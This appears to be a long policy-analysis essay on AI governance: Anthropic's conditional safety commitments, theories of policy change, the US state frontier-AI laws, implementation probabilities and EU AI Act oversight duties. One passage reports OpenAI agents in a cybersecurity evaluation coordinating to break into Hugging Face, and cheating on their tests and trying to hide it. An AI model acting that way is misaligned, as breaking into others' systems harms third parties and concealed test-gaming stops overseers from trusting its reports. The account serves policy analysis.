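The new policy keeps some safeguards that Anthropic plans to maintain regardless of what others do, and adds conditional commitments. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This is close to what the leader does in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where only a lead allows a team to take precautions.

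Anthropic promises that if there is strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier can make a strong case for their own safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from this promise, even though four firms are enough to make restraint worthwhile in the ten-firm case. The condition also depends on what rivals have already achieved, so if every developer adopted the same wording, they could all wait for one another. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough.

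In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and says it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges." Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center's charges include the dropped pause commitments and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. "Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation. The lobbying charge matters more here. A company that would lose too much by stopping alone should welcome a rule that stops everyone, so its record on legislation is a good test of whether it means what it says about collective action.

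The evidence on that is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law with mandatory audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Weighing this against the Center's accusation would require comparing Anthropic's public arguments with the amendments it requested to particular bills.

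Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This shows that a developer can exercise at least some restraint on its own. But it does not quite contradict the February decision, because a company can keep developing models it doesn't release, and Amodei still calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic can also end this pause whenever it likes, so its rivals have little to rely on.

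### The case for going first

Amodei argues that one company can change what its rivals do, through what he calls a "Race to the Top." He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

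In the ten-firm case, a firm that holds back alone loses 2. If it hopes exactly three others will follow, going first is worthwhile only if the chance of that is better than two in three. If it hopes to bring about a rule that binds all ten, a chance of about 22% is enough, because the gain is much larger. If customers would pay a restrained firm more than 2 extra, holding back is worthwhile whatever the others do.

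Some evidence suggests that the 2023 policy worked in this way. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) judged that parts of the old policy's "theory of change" had succeeded, and that the policy had led Anthropic's own staff to build better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for those laws. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the policy.

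Other parts failed. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. Biological risk was especially unclear, and by the time a long laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were already available. Governments moved slowly, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve.

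The safety measures that spread were fairly cheap. Anthropic writes that it could implement its current safeguards at reasonable cost, and its review gives no example of a rival committing to an expensive pause. By July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a retreat across the industry. Other companies will presumably also be influenced when a company abandons its commitments, if those commitments could set a norm in the first place.

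The strategy may also speed up the race it is meant to improve. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence on safety but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the influence doesn't justify the acceleration if safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate, particularly since a company can set an example from second place. He also worries that applicants may praise a practice to get the job, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it.

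A planner who needs one company to go first should therefore choose an action that the company can sustain for years and that a regulator could easily adopt as a rule. Publishing how often the board reviews its AI's decisions would probably qualify, but probably not bringing back weekly check-ins while every competitor does without them.

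## Finding a route through the policy process

The ten firms would all welcome a rule that stopped them from delegating, but a legislature or regulator would still have to adopt it. Political scientists have three well-known theories of how policies change. John Kingdon's is mainly about timing, and Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith's is about alliances. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why a policy can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. A planner can use all three to decide whom to approach and when, although none is much good at predicting which proposals will pass.

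American states are a good recent test case for them. California's governor vetoed the AI bill SB 1047, but within two years he and two other governors had signed laws with a similar aim.

### Having a proposal ready

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that run through a government more or less separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see some conditions as problems they should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes possible when the three meet during a short "policy window," for instance after a disaster or an election. Kingdon called people who try to join the streams policy entrepreneurs.

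His main lesson is to prepare the proposal before anyone asks for it. Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that officials' attention moves on quickly, while a workable proposal can take years to develop and win acceptance. Suppose the chance of a window opening in any year is one in four. A team with a finished proposal has a 68% chance of at least one window in the next four years (1 − 0.75⁴). If the team spends the first two years writing its proposal, the chance of a window in the remaining two is 44%. A team that starts writing only when a window opens will probably miss it.

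Some windows are predictable. Cairney cites a study of Canadian politics in which elections opened windows more often than anything else did, so a team can plan around the electoral calendar. He also suggests borrowing a proposal that another government has tested, and starting with a small government, where one person can have more influence over all three streams.

The theory is popular, with 311 applications published between 2000 and 2014, but Cairney complains that most scholars apply it superficially. It is also hard to prove wrong, because a researcher can say that the streams had met if a bill passed and had not met if it failed.

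A proposal that has officials' attention still has to be adopted. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes later versions of the theory that split the window into an agenda window, when a problem is linked to a proposal, and a decision window, when the proposal's supporters have to find the votes and get past anyone with a veto.

### Knowing which beliefs will bend

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's advocacy coalition framework is about the officials, lobbyists, journalists, researchers and others who work on a policy area for a decade or more. They form coalitions with others who share their beliefs, and they coordinate what they do.

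These beliefs come in three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust markets. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one area, such as the view that governments should regulate AI developers before they cause harm. Secondary beliefs concern details such as deadlines and the size of fines. People almost never change their deep core beliefs and rarely change their policy core beliefs, but they will often compromise on the details.

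The framework describes four routes to major change. A shock from outside the policy area, such as a recession or a change of government, can shift power between coalitions, and so can a disaster within the area. Either one only creates an opening, which a coalition still has to use. Coalitions can also learn from evidence over many years, or negotiate when neither side can bear the stalemate any longer.

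For a researcher, this means finding out which coalition would take up and promote a finding, and which details that coalition's opponents might concede. Hoping to convert the opponents is usually a mistake. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, offers a little evidence of this for AI bills. It reconstructed how interested parties respond to such bills, and only one of the 370 moves in the reconstruction converted anyone's stance, a pattern it describes as "coalition maintenance, not persuasion." But the reconstruction was less accurate for companies and regulators, whose stances matter a great deal.

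Most support for the framework comes from case studies. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) catalogued 161 applications from 2007 to 2014, and an earlier review had covered another 80. Researchers chose these cases and often knew how they had ended, so the number of applications is better evidence that the framework helps describe events than that it can predict them.

In *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Pechmann and Hinkel (2026) address another long-standing criticism, that studies using the framework neglect self-interest. Self-interest matters for competitive delegation because a company may agree that the practice is harmful and still lobby to protect its profits. A rule that costs the company less might change its position.

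### Choosing the venue

Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium starts from the fact that governments can attend to only a few issues at once. They leave the rest to small groups of specialists, who make minor adjustments. When one interest dominates such a group, it has a policy monopoly. A widely accepted image of the policy protects the monopoly from outsiders. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had such a monopoly while people associated it with progress and expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to danger and environmental damage.

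A venue is any body with the authority to decide an issue, such as a court, a committee or a state legislature. People who lose in one can try another, and a new image of the issue can help them get a hearing there. Policy may then change quickly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes how press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on crime rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

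The best evidence for the theory comes from budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues looked at yearly changes in 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2003. They found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would produce. If officials adjusted smoothly to events, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Studies in Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium found the same pattern as in America.

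This is much stronger support than a collection of case studies, but it describes the overall pattern across thousands of decisions, so a planner can't use it to predict when the next big change will come. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations."

The practical advice is to list every venue that could act and ask which image of the problem would give each one a reason to act. But changing venue is harder than it sounds. Cairney once treated Scotland's ban on smoking in public places as the first of potentially many such moves, but saw no other example in ten years. Opponents can also change venue. When groups supporting immigrants won cases in national courts in Europe, their opponents took the issue to the European Union and weakened those victories.

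### From a veto to three state laws

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), in February 2024. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that the bill was revised several times in response to feedback. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

| Bill | Result | Main requirements for large developers |
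|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plans, yearly audits, the ability to shut models down, liability for severe harm |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | Published safety plans, faster incident reports |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed, July 2026 | Much the same as California and New York, with yearly independent audits |

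In Kingdon's terms, SB 1047 got through the agenda window but failed in the decision window. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's approach. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

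Newsom then asked a panel of experts for advice, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow many of the panel's recommendations. That gave the governor a proposal that his own advisers had helped shape.

But his stated objections can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53 also applies only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing, and it places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The duties changed much more than the threshold. SB 53 required far less of the companies because it left out the shutdown requirement, the audits and the liability for harm.

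The coalitions changed less than the bill did. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), SB 1047's three sponsors promised to keep working on AI safety legislation. Two of them, Encode and Economic Security California Action, later sponsored SB 53. They gave up contested details but kept their policy core belief that a state should regulate developers before a disaster. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024) reports that the Chamber of Commerce had urged a veto, and that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53.

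Self-interest could explain that endorsement equally well. By 2025 the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so a law requiring them would add little burden for Anthropic and would stop its rivals from abandoning theirs. Two years is too short to choose between these explanations, since Sabatier thought researchers should follow a policy area for at least ten.

The later laws show the value of borrowing an existing proposal. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53 before she signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template. Illinois then restored yearly audits, which California had dropped after its 2024 bill was vetoed. According to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, the state's Senate passed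 the bill by 52 votes to 5. The audit requirement was uncontroversial in Illinois less than two years after the veto, by which time lawmakers had grown used to the rest of the package.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Baumgartner and Jones's theory best fits the contest between the states and the federal government. It fits the rest of the story less well because frontier AI was too new to have a settled policy monopoly.

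Congress had passed no comparable law, so supporters of regulation went to the states. The Daily Herald quotes Illinois governor JB Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Opponents tried to move the decision back to the federal level. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

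An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the three states went ahead with theirs. Lawmakers estimate that these states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework" because a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state. Congress could still replace them with a weaker federal law.

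States can close off venues too. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law reserves AI regulation to the state, which stops cities from making their own rules. A research group that hoped to persuade Chicago to try a structural measure would have to go to the state legislature instead.

### What a structural finding could have added

These laws mainly target sudden disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If 5,000 companies each lost $1 million because nobody was supervising their AI, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. The law would also not cover a benefits agency whose staff slowly forget how to decide claims, because it regulates the companies that develop frontier models, not the organisations that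 use them.

A structural finding would probably have had its best chance in the spring of 2025, when Newsom's panel published a draft report and invited comments. A proposal to regulate every employer that uses AI would have been a different bill with many more opponents, but a team could have asked for something smaller.

For example, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If researchers had found that developers let AI make more of their safety decisions whenever a rival did, they could have proposed that each summary also state what share of those decisions a person had reviewed. This would have added one figure to a document that developers had to write anyway. Regulators could have used these figures to see competitive delegation happening across the industry, although reporting them would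 not have slowed it.

Nobody can know whether Newsom would have accepted even that. The team would also have needed its result by early 2025, so it would have had to start the study before SB 53 existed.

The framing of such a finding could matter as much as its timing. Signé cites a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff that compared attention to AI among the public on social media and in Congress. Public discussion of AI's economic effects influenced what members of Congress paid attention to, but discussion of its ethics did not. If the same is true in state legislatures, a study of gradual disempowerment might attract more attention from legislators with evidence about wages and tax revenue than with an argument about human influence.

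### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chris Painter, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

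Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. The three state legislatures had passed their frontier AI bills before this one, so it clearly wasn't necessary for such laws to pass. It is unclear whether it created an opportunity for measures that change the incentives of all developers, or only for rules on containing AI agents.

The event drew attention. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told the company in August to preserve its records. In September, senators from both parties demanded information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day after a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI.

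Getting attention for an issue is easier than getting a decision on it. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* that, in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, institutional resistance to change grows as an issue moves from the agenda towards a final decision. Thomas Birkland found that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows. In Signé's summary, it helps if the public is already interested, the cause and harm are clear, and organised groups are ready to act.

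For containment, the break-in provided all of these. OpenAI was an obvious culprit and Hugging Face an obvious victim. Researchers who had studied such behaviour for years offered proposals. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, asked for independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring, and models whose reasoning people can still inspect. The advocacy group's lawsuit asks a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission.

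Having a culprit was less helpful to anyone offering a structural explanation. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, had called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless." That may be fair, but it makes the problem look like one company's bad judgement. Someone looking for a structural cause would ask whether other developers under the same pressure would have taken the same risk.

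Liability is the partial exception. Hawley's principle was "if you break it, you pay for it," and the law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if nobody can show it was careless. Such a rule would change what every developer gains by cutting corners. But Ohm's suggestion covered only physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure, so it would miss harms that build up slowly across many companies.

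Competition did come up at the hearing, mostly as a reason for caution about restrictions. Senator Gary Peters feared that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. These senators, who can vote on legislation, disagreed about a factual question, and good evidence on how Chinese regulators treat autonomous agents might have helped settle it. Peters, who described policymakers as caught between a rock and a hard place, seems like a promising person to approach.

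So far, the break-in seems to have opened a policy window for containment and perhaps liability, but much less for wider structural measures. But this is one event, and someone with a structural proposal ready might have achieved more. The records OpenAI must preserve could still help. As in the Uber crash, investigators might find competitive pressure behind the failure. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI whether a rival's release date affected how many agents it ran or how closely staff watched them.

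### Choosing a route

Suppose a team wants large companies to publish how often their boards review the decisions that AI makes. It can plan its route in four steps.

1. **Find the venue.** The team lists the bodies with authority over the issue, checks which of them already does something similar, and asks who could overrule it. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to describe how their boards oversee cybersecurity risks. A question about AI would extend that form, whereas the state laws on frontier AI don't cover companies that only use it.

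2. **Find the coalition.** Pension funds might want the figures because they own shares in these companies, and so might firms that insure directors. Companies with few reviews will probably resist. The team should decide in advance which details it could give up, such as how soon companies have to publish, and which it could not, such as using the same definition of a review for everyone.

3. **Write the proposal.** It should include the wording of the rule, an estimate of what compliance would cost, and results from a few companies that have tried it. An official should be able to use it within a week of asking.

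4. **Choose the events to prepare for.** An election or a new head of the commission is easy to put in a calendar. A less predictable event might be the collapse of a large company after its AI made a series of decisions that no director had looked at. The team should collect figures on other companies before that happens, because otherwise investigators will probably treat the collapse as one board's mistake.

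## Estimating how much is lost between decision and practice

Suppose the commission adopts the rule, and large companies have to publish how often their boards review AI's decisions. A lawyer at each company then decides what counts as a review, someone else counts the reviews, and an official at the commission might not read the result. The rule could lose some of its effect at every step. Political scientists call this stage implementation, and their best-known study of it examines a programme that almost everyone involved said they supported.

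### Seventy clearances in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a new US federal agency, announced public works in Oakland, California, that would create 3,000 jobs. It had about $23 million to spend and wanted the jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. In one project, the Port of Oakland would use the agency's money to build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways, which would hire and train local people.

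*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) describes what happened next. World Airways refused any contract that let the agency take its money back if the company hired too few people. It would promise only to write a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port asked for nearly $5 million more for the hangar. The agency used the request to press for more minority hiring, then rejected the request in early 1969. World Airways then replaced its plan with a weaker one. The training scheme needed approval from the company, the EDA, a California state department and parts of two other federal departments. After almost two years of reviews, one of those departments vetoed it. The Port didn't hire architects for the hangar until 1971. By then the EDA had spent about $10 million, and fewer than 100 people had new jobs.

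Oakland's mayor disputed the verdict, writing to the *New York Times* that a marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, found the dispute hard to settle because the regular employment figures covered five counties. Miernyk also counted more than $26 million spent on 53 projects in the city by the end of 1972. The mayor's figure came from the Port, which had received much of the money, and doesn't show how many of the jobs would have come anyway. But public works take years to attract employers, so Pressman and Wildavsky may well have counted too early.

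The delays are better established than the final number of jobs. The money was available, local leaders were in favour and there was little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character." They counted 30 decision points and 70 clearances, which were separate agreements needed before the work could proceed. People who wanted the programme to succeed still had other priorities. According to Miernyk, for example, the agency's head office did not seem to share the urgency of the young staff it had sent to speed things up.

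If each of the 70 clearances has a 95% chance of being granted and they are independent, the chance of getting them all is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 49%. If officials handle the clearances one after another and each takes three weeks, getting all 70 also takes about four years.

This calculation made the book famous, but one city is weak evidence for a general law, especially since Pressman and Wildavsky studied a programme that had visibly gone wrong. O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, adds that they fitted the theory to the story afterwards and ignored earlier public administration research while claiming to have found almost none.

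### Retries and alternative routes

The calculation also proves too much. If it described most government programmes, hardly any would work, yet pensions arrive and roads get built.

One reason is that a refusal is often not final. If each of the 70 clearances has a 95% chance of being granted and the applicant gets only one try at each, the chance of getting all 70 is 3%. If the applicant can try once more after each refusal, with the same 95% chance, the probability of getting each clearance rises to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to 84%.

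The plans in a theory of change usually have fewer links, but they are weaker. For example, a plan might have six links, each with a 0.8 chance of success.

| Plan | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 0.8⁶ | 0.26 |
| One chain, with one retry at each link | (1 − 0.2²)⁶ | 0.78 |
| Three separate chains, any of which is enough | 1 − (1 − 0.26)³ | 0.60 |

Retries do better than extra routes here because a retry repeats only the link that failed, while a new route has to get through all six. Six retries could also cost much less than two more campaigns, though some links allow no retry. For example, a legislature that votes a bill down may not reconsider it for years.

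### When links fail together

These figures assume that failures are independent, like coin tosses. In politics, the same recession or election can damage every link at once.

Suppose each link succeeds with probability 0.95 in a friendly political climate and 0.4 in a hostile one, and the chance of a friendly climate is 0.7. The average link then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785. Six independent links with that average would all succeed with probability 0.785⁶, or 0.23. But when they share a climate, the chance is

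0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.4⁶ = 0.52.

The shared climate more than doubles the chance that the whole chain succeeds, because most of the failures happen in the same bad years. A single failure breaks the chain, so clustered failures break it less often than the same number spread across more years.

Backups become less valuable for the same reason.

| Plan | If all links are independent | If they share a climate |
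|---|---|---|
| One chain | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| One retry at each link | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Three routes | 0.55 | 0.69 |

A planner who knew that one route had a 0.52 chance of success and treated three such routes as independent would put the chance that at least one succeeds at 1 − 0.48³ = 0.89. The true chance is 0.69, because all three almost certainly fail in a hostile climate. Adding more routes of the same kind could barely raise it above 0.7.

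Waiting to retry a route can therefore be better than adding a second one. Trying two routes in the same climate gives a 0.65 chance that at least one succeeds. Trying one route now and again after the next election, when the climate may have changed, gives a 0.77 chance of success. This assumes that the new climate doesn't depend on the old one, and that acting later would still prevent the harm. A second route helps more if it would fail for different reasons than the first. For example, a change of government might end a new regulation without affecting an insurer's application form.

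### Objections to multiplying

Critics have made much the same objections to the Oakland calculation. Elinor Bowen argued in 1982 that clearances are often not independent and that officials can improve their odds. They can ask again, cut the parts of a policy that need the most approvals, or win over a few prominent supporters early so that others follow. They can also bundle several approvals into one decision. If the Oakland officials had grouped 70 clearances into 10 bundles, each with the same 95% chance as a single clearance, the chance of success would have been 60%.

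Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, was more critical. He concluded that the model's result depends on its assumptions and computations, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another. This fits the Oakland case quite well, since World Airways could threaten to walk away and the EDA had little leverage to stop it.

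Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized this kind of reasoning more generally in 2016 and called it the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% for all six. By March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

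Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages tend to make three mistakes. They estimate the probability of a late stage without supposing that all the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook other possible ways to reach the outcome. And they avoid giving probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding enough stages makes any outcome look unlikely.

The first mistake is the most important for a planner, and the shared-climate example shows how large it can be. Each link in that chain has a 0.785 chance on its own, but every success is evidence that the climate is friendly. The chance of the next link, given that all the earlier ones succeeded, therefore rises:

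0.79, 0.87, 0.91, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the right answer, 0.52. Raising 0.785 to the sixth power gives 0.23. Multiplying is valid as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier successes.

Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never using the method, which seems too strong. He singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he would want to see more examples before calling the approach a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used it all the time. Another defended Yudkowsky, arguing that most people can't adjust about 30 probabilities for every earlier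 surprise, which is a good reason to use six links instead.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many ways for an event to happen can make it look almost certain. Charities and research groups seem more likely to make this mistake about their own plans, since they are reluctant to give funders reasons to say no.

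### Asking for the probabilities

A team can get better estimates by asking about the links in order and describing each success concretely. To estimate whether the retailer's recruitment director will extend the trial, the team could ask, "It is next March. Managers in 16 stores have ranked their applicants, and staff turnover has fallen. How did that happen, and what does the director do now?" This is better than asking only how likely the director is to extend the trial, which can lead people to picture the average director. Anyone who has just explained why 16 stores cooperated will probably consider an extension more likely.

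The number of links in a chain is partly a matter of taste, so the estimate shouldn't depend on it. If a link has a 0.8 chance of success and someone splits it in two, each half needs a chance of about 0.89 to leave the total unchanged. Giving each half 0.8 instead lowers the total to 0.64 with no new evidence to justify it. A simple check is to have half the team estimate the chain as a whole and the other half estimate it link by link. If the answers are 50% and 5%, the team should find out why before using either number.

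Past cases can also help a team estimate these losses. American city departments adopted 27% of the messages they had tested, so a team that gives a similar link a 90% chance of holding should be able to explain what is different this time. Team members could also each imagine that the plan has failed and write a short account of how. If several accounts include the same event, such as a new minister or a budget cut, the links probably depend on the same conditions.

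### Partial success

Each of the seventy clearances is either given or not, but most links in a theory of change can partly succeed. A regulator might inspect only some employers, or a manager might read applications carefully until the December rush.

Suppose each of six links passes on the full effect with probability 0.6 and half of it with probability 0.4. On average, each link passes on 80% of the effect and the chain delivers 26%, the same as before. But this chain can't fail completely. It has a 5% chance of delivering the full effect and a 54% chance of delivering at least a quarter of it.

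Whether a quarter of the intended effect is useful depends on the policy. A benefits agency that keeps a quarter of its caseworkers practised at handling claims can still pay the most urgent ones when its AI fails. But if only a quarter of the competitors in an industry hold back from delegating to AI, they may lose their customers to the rest and start delegating too. A planner should first ask how much of the effect is needed for the result to be useful, then how likely the policy is to achieve that much.

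### Where the losses come from

A probability for each link doesn't explain why the link might fail. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) gives one of the best explanations, in a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public on a government's behalf. These workers have too many cases and too little time, and their rules can't cover every situation, so they cope by inventing shortcuts, such as sorting people into rough types or giving most of their attention to cases that look likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

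On this view, someone can depart from a policy without being lazy or opposed to it. Telling a caseworker to take more care won't help much if she still has 60 files to finish by Friday. Finding out which shortcuts she takes and why would be more useful.

Richard Matland's 1995 ambiguity-conflict model is about policies rather than workers. He asked how clear a policy's goals and methods are, and how much the people involved disagree about it. The answers suggest what will decide the outcome.

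| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear policy** | Resources. With enough money and staff, it should work | Power. Someone has to compel or pay those who object |
| **Ambiguous policy** | Local conditions. Each place does something different | The strength of local coalitions. Where supporters are weak, little changes |

The campaign to eradicate smallpox was clear and mostly uncontroversial, so money and organisation achieved a lot. When the American preschool programme Head Start began, people agreed that poor children needed help but did not know what would work, and local centres varied greatly.

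The model implies that making a law more precise can restart the argument over it, because vague wording is often what lets opponents agree. In Oakland, everyone could support jobs for the unemployed until the EDA asked what would happen to its money if World Airways didn't provide the jobs.

Both theories are more useful for identifying where losses might occur than for predicting how large they will be. A planner can use Lipsky's theory to examine the last link, where someone handles a case, and Matland's to examine the earlier links.

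### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, which develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to design each system so that a person can effectively oversee it. Oversight includes understanding the system's limits, overruling it and stopping it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

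The duty is one of the closest things in current law to a brake on competitive delegation, because it will bind every rival in the European market at once. But it reduces the harm only if someone eventually corrects a wrong decision, and that correction depends on six earlier steps.

| Who acts | What they have to do | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislators | Put the duty into law and bring it into force | Passed in 2024, but start date delayed |
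| Standards bodies | Say in technical terms what oversight requires | Delayed; still a draft |
| Providers | Build systems that people can understand, overrule and stop | Untested |
| National authorities | Check providers and deployers, and penalise those that fall short | Delayed in some countries; untested on this duty |
| Deployers | Give a trained person the authority and time to review decisions | Untested |
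| The reviewer | Notice a wrong decision and change it | Untested under this law |

"Untested" here means no authority has yet been able to enforce the duty. Some companies already have people review AI decisions, for their own reasons or because of other laws.

The standard matters because "effectively oversee" can be read in many ways. Harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. By October 2025 the work was so late that they adopted a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If national members approve a draft at the consultation stage, the bodies can skip the final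 vote and leave any comments for the next version.

That may have helped with some standards. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) records that the quality management standard passed on 12 July. The human oversight standard was still a draft in September, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards institute.

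The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products a year later. Six days before the first date, an amendment to the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), came into force and postponed both. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, a delay of one year (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

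Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons in the amendment's opening text. The standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise the rules and assess compliance, which made complying harder than expected. A planner who had treated standards and national authorities as separate links, each with its own chance of failing, would have missed how their delays combined to reopen the law itself, a link that had looked finished.

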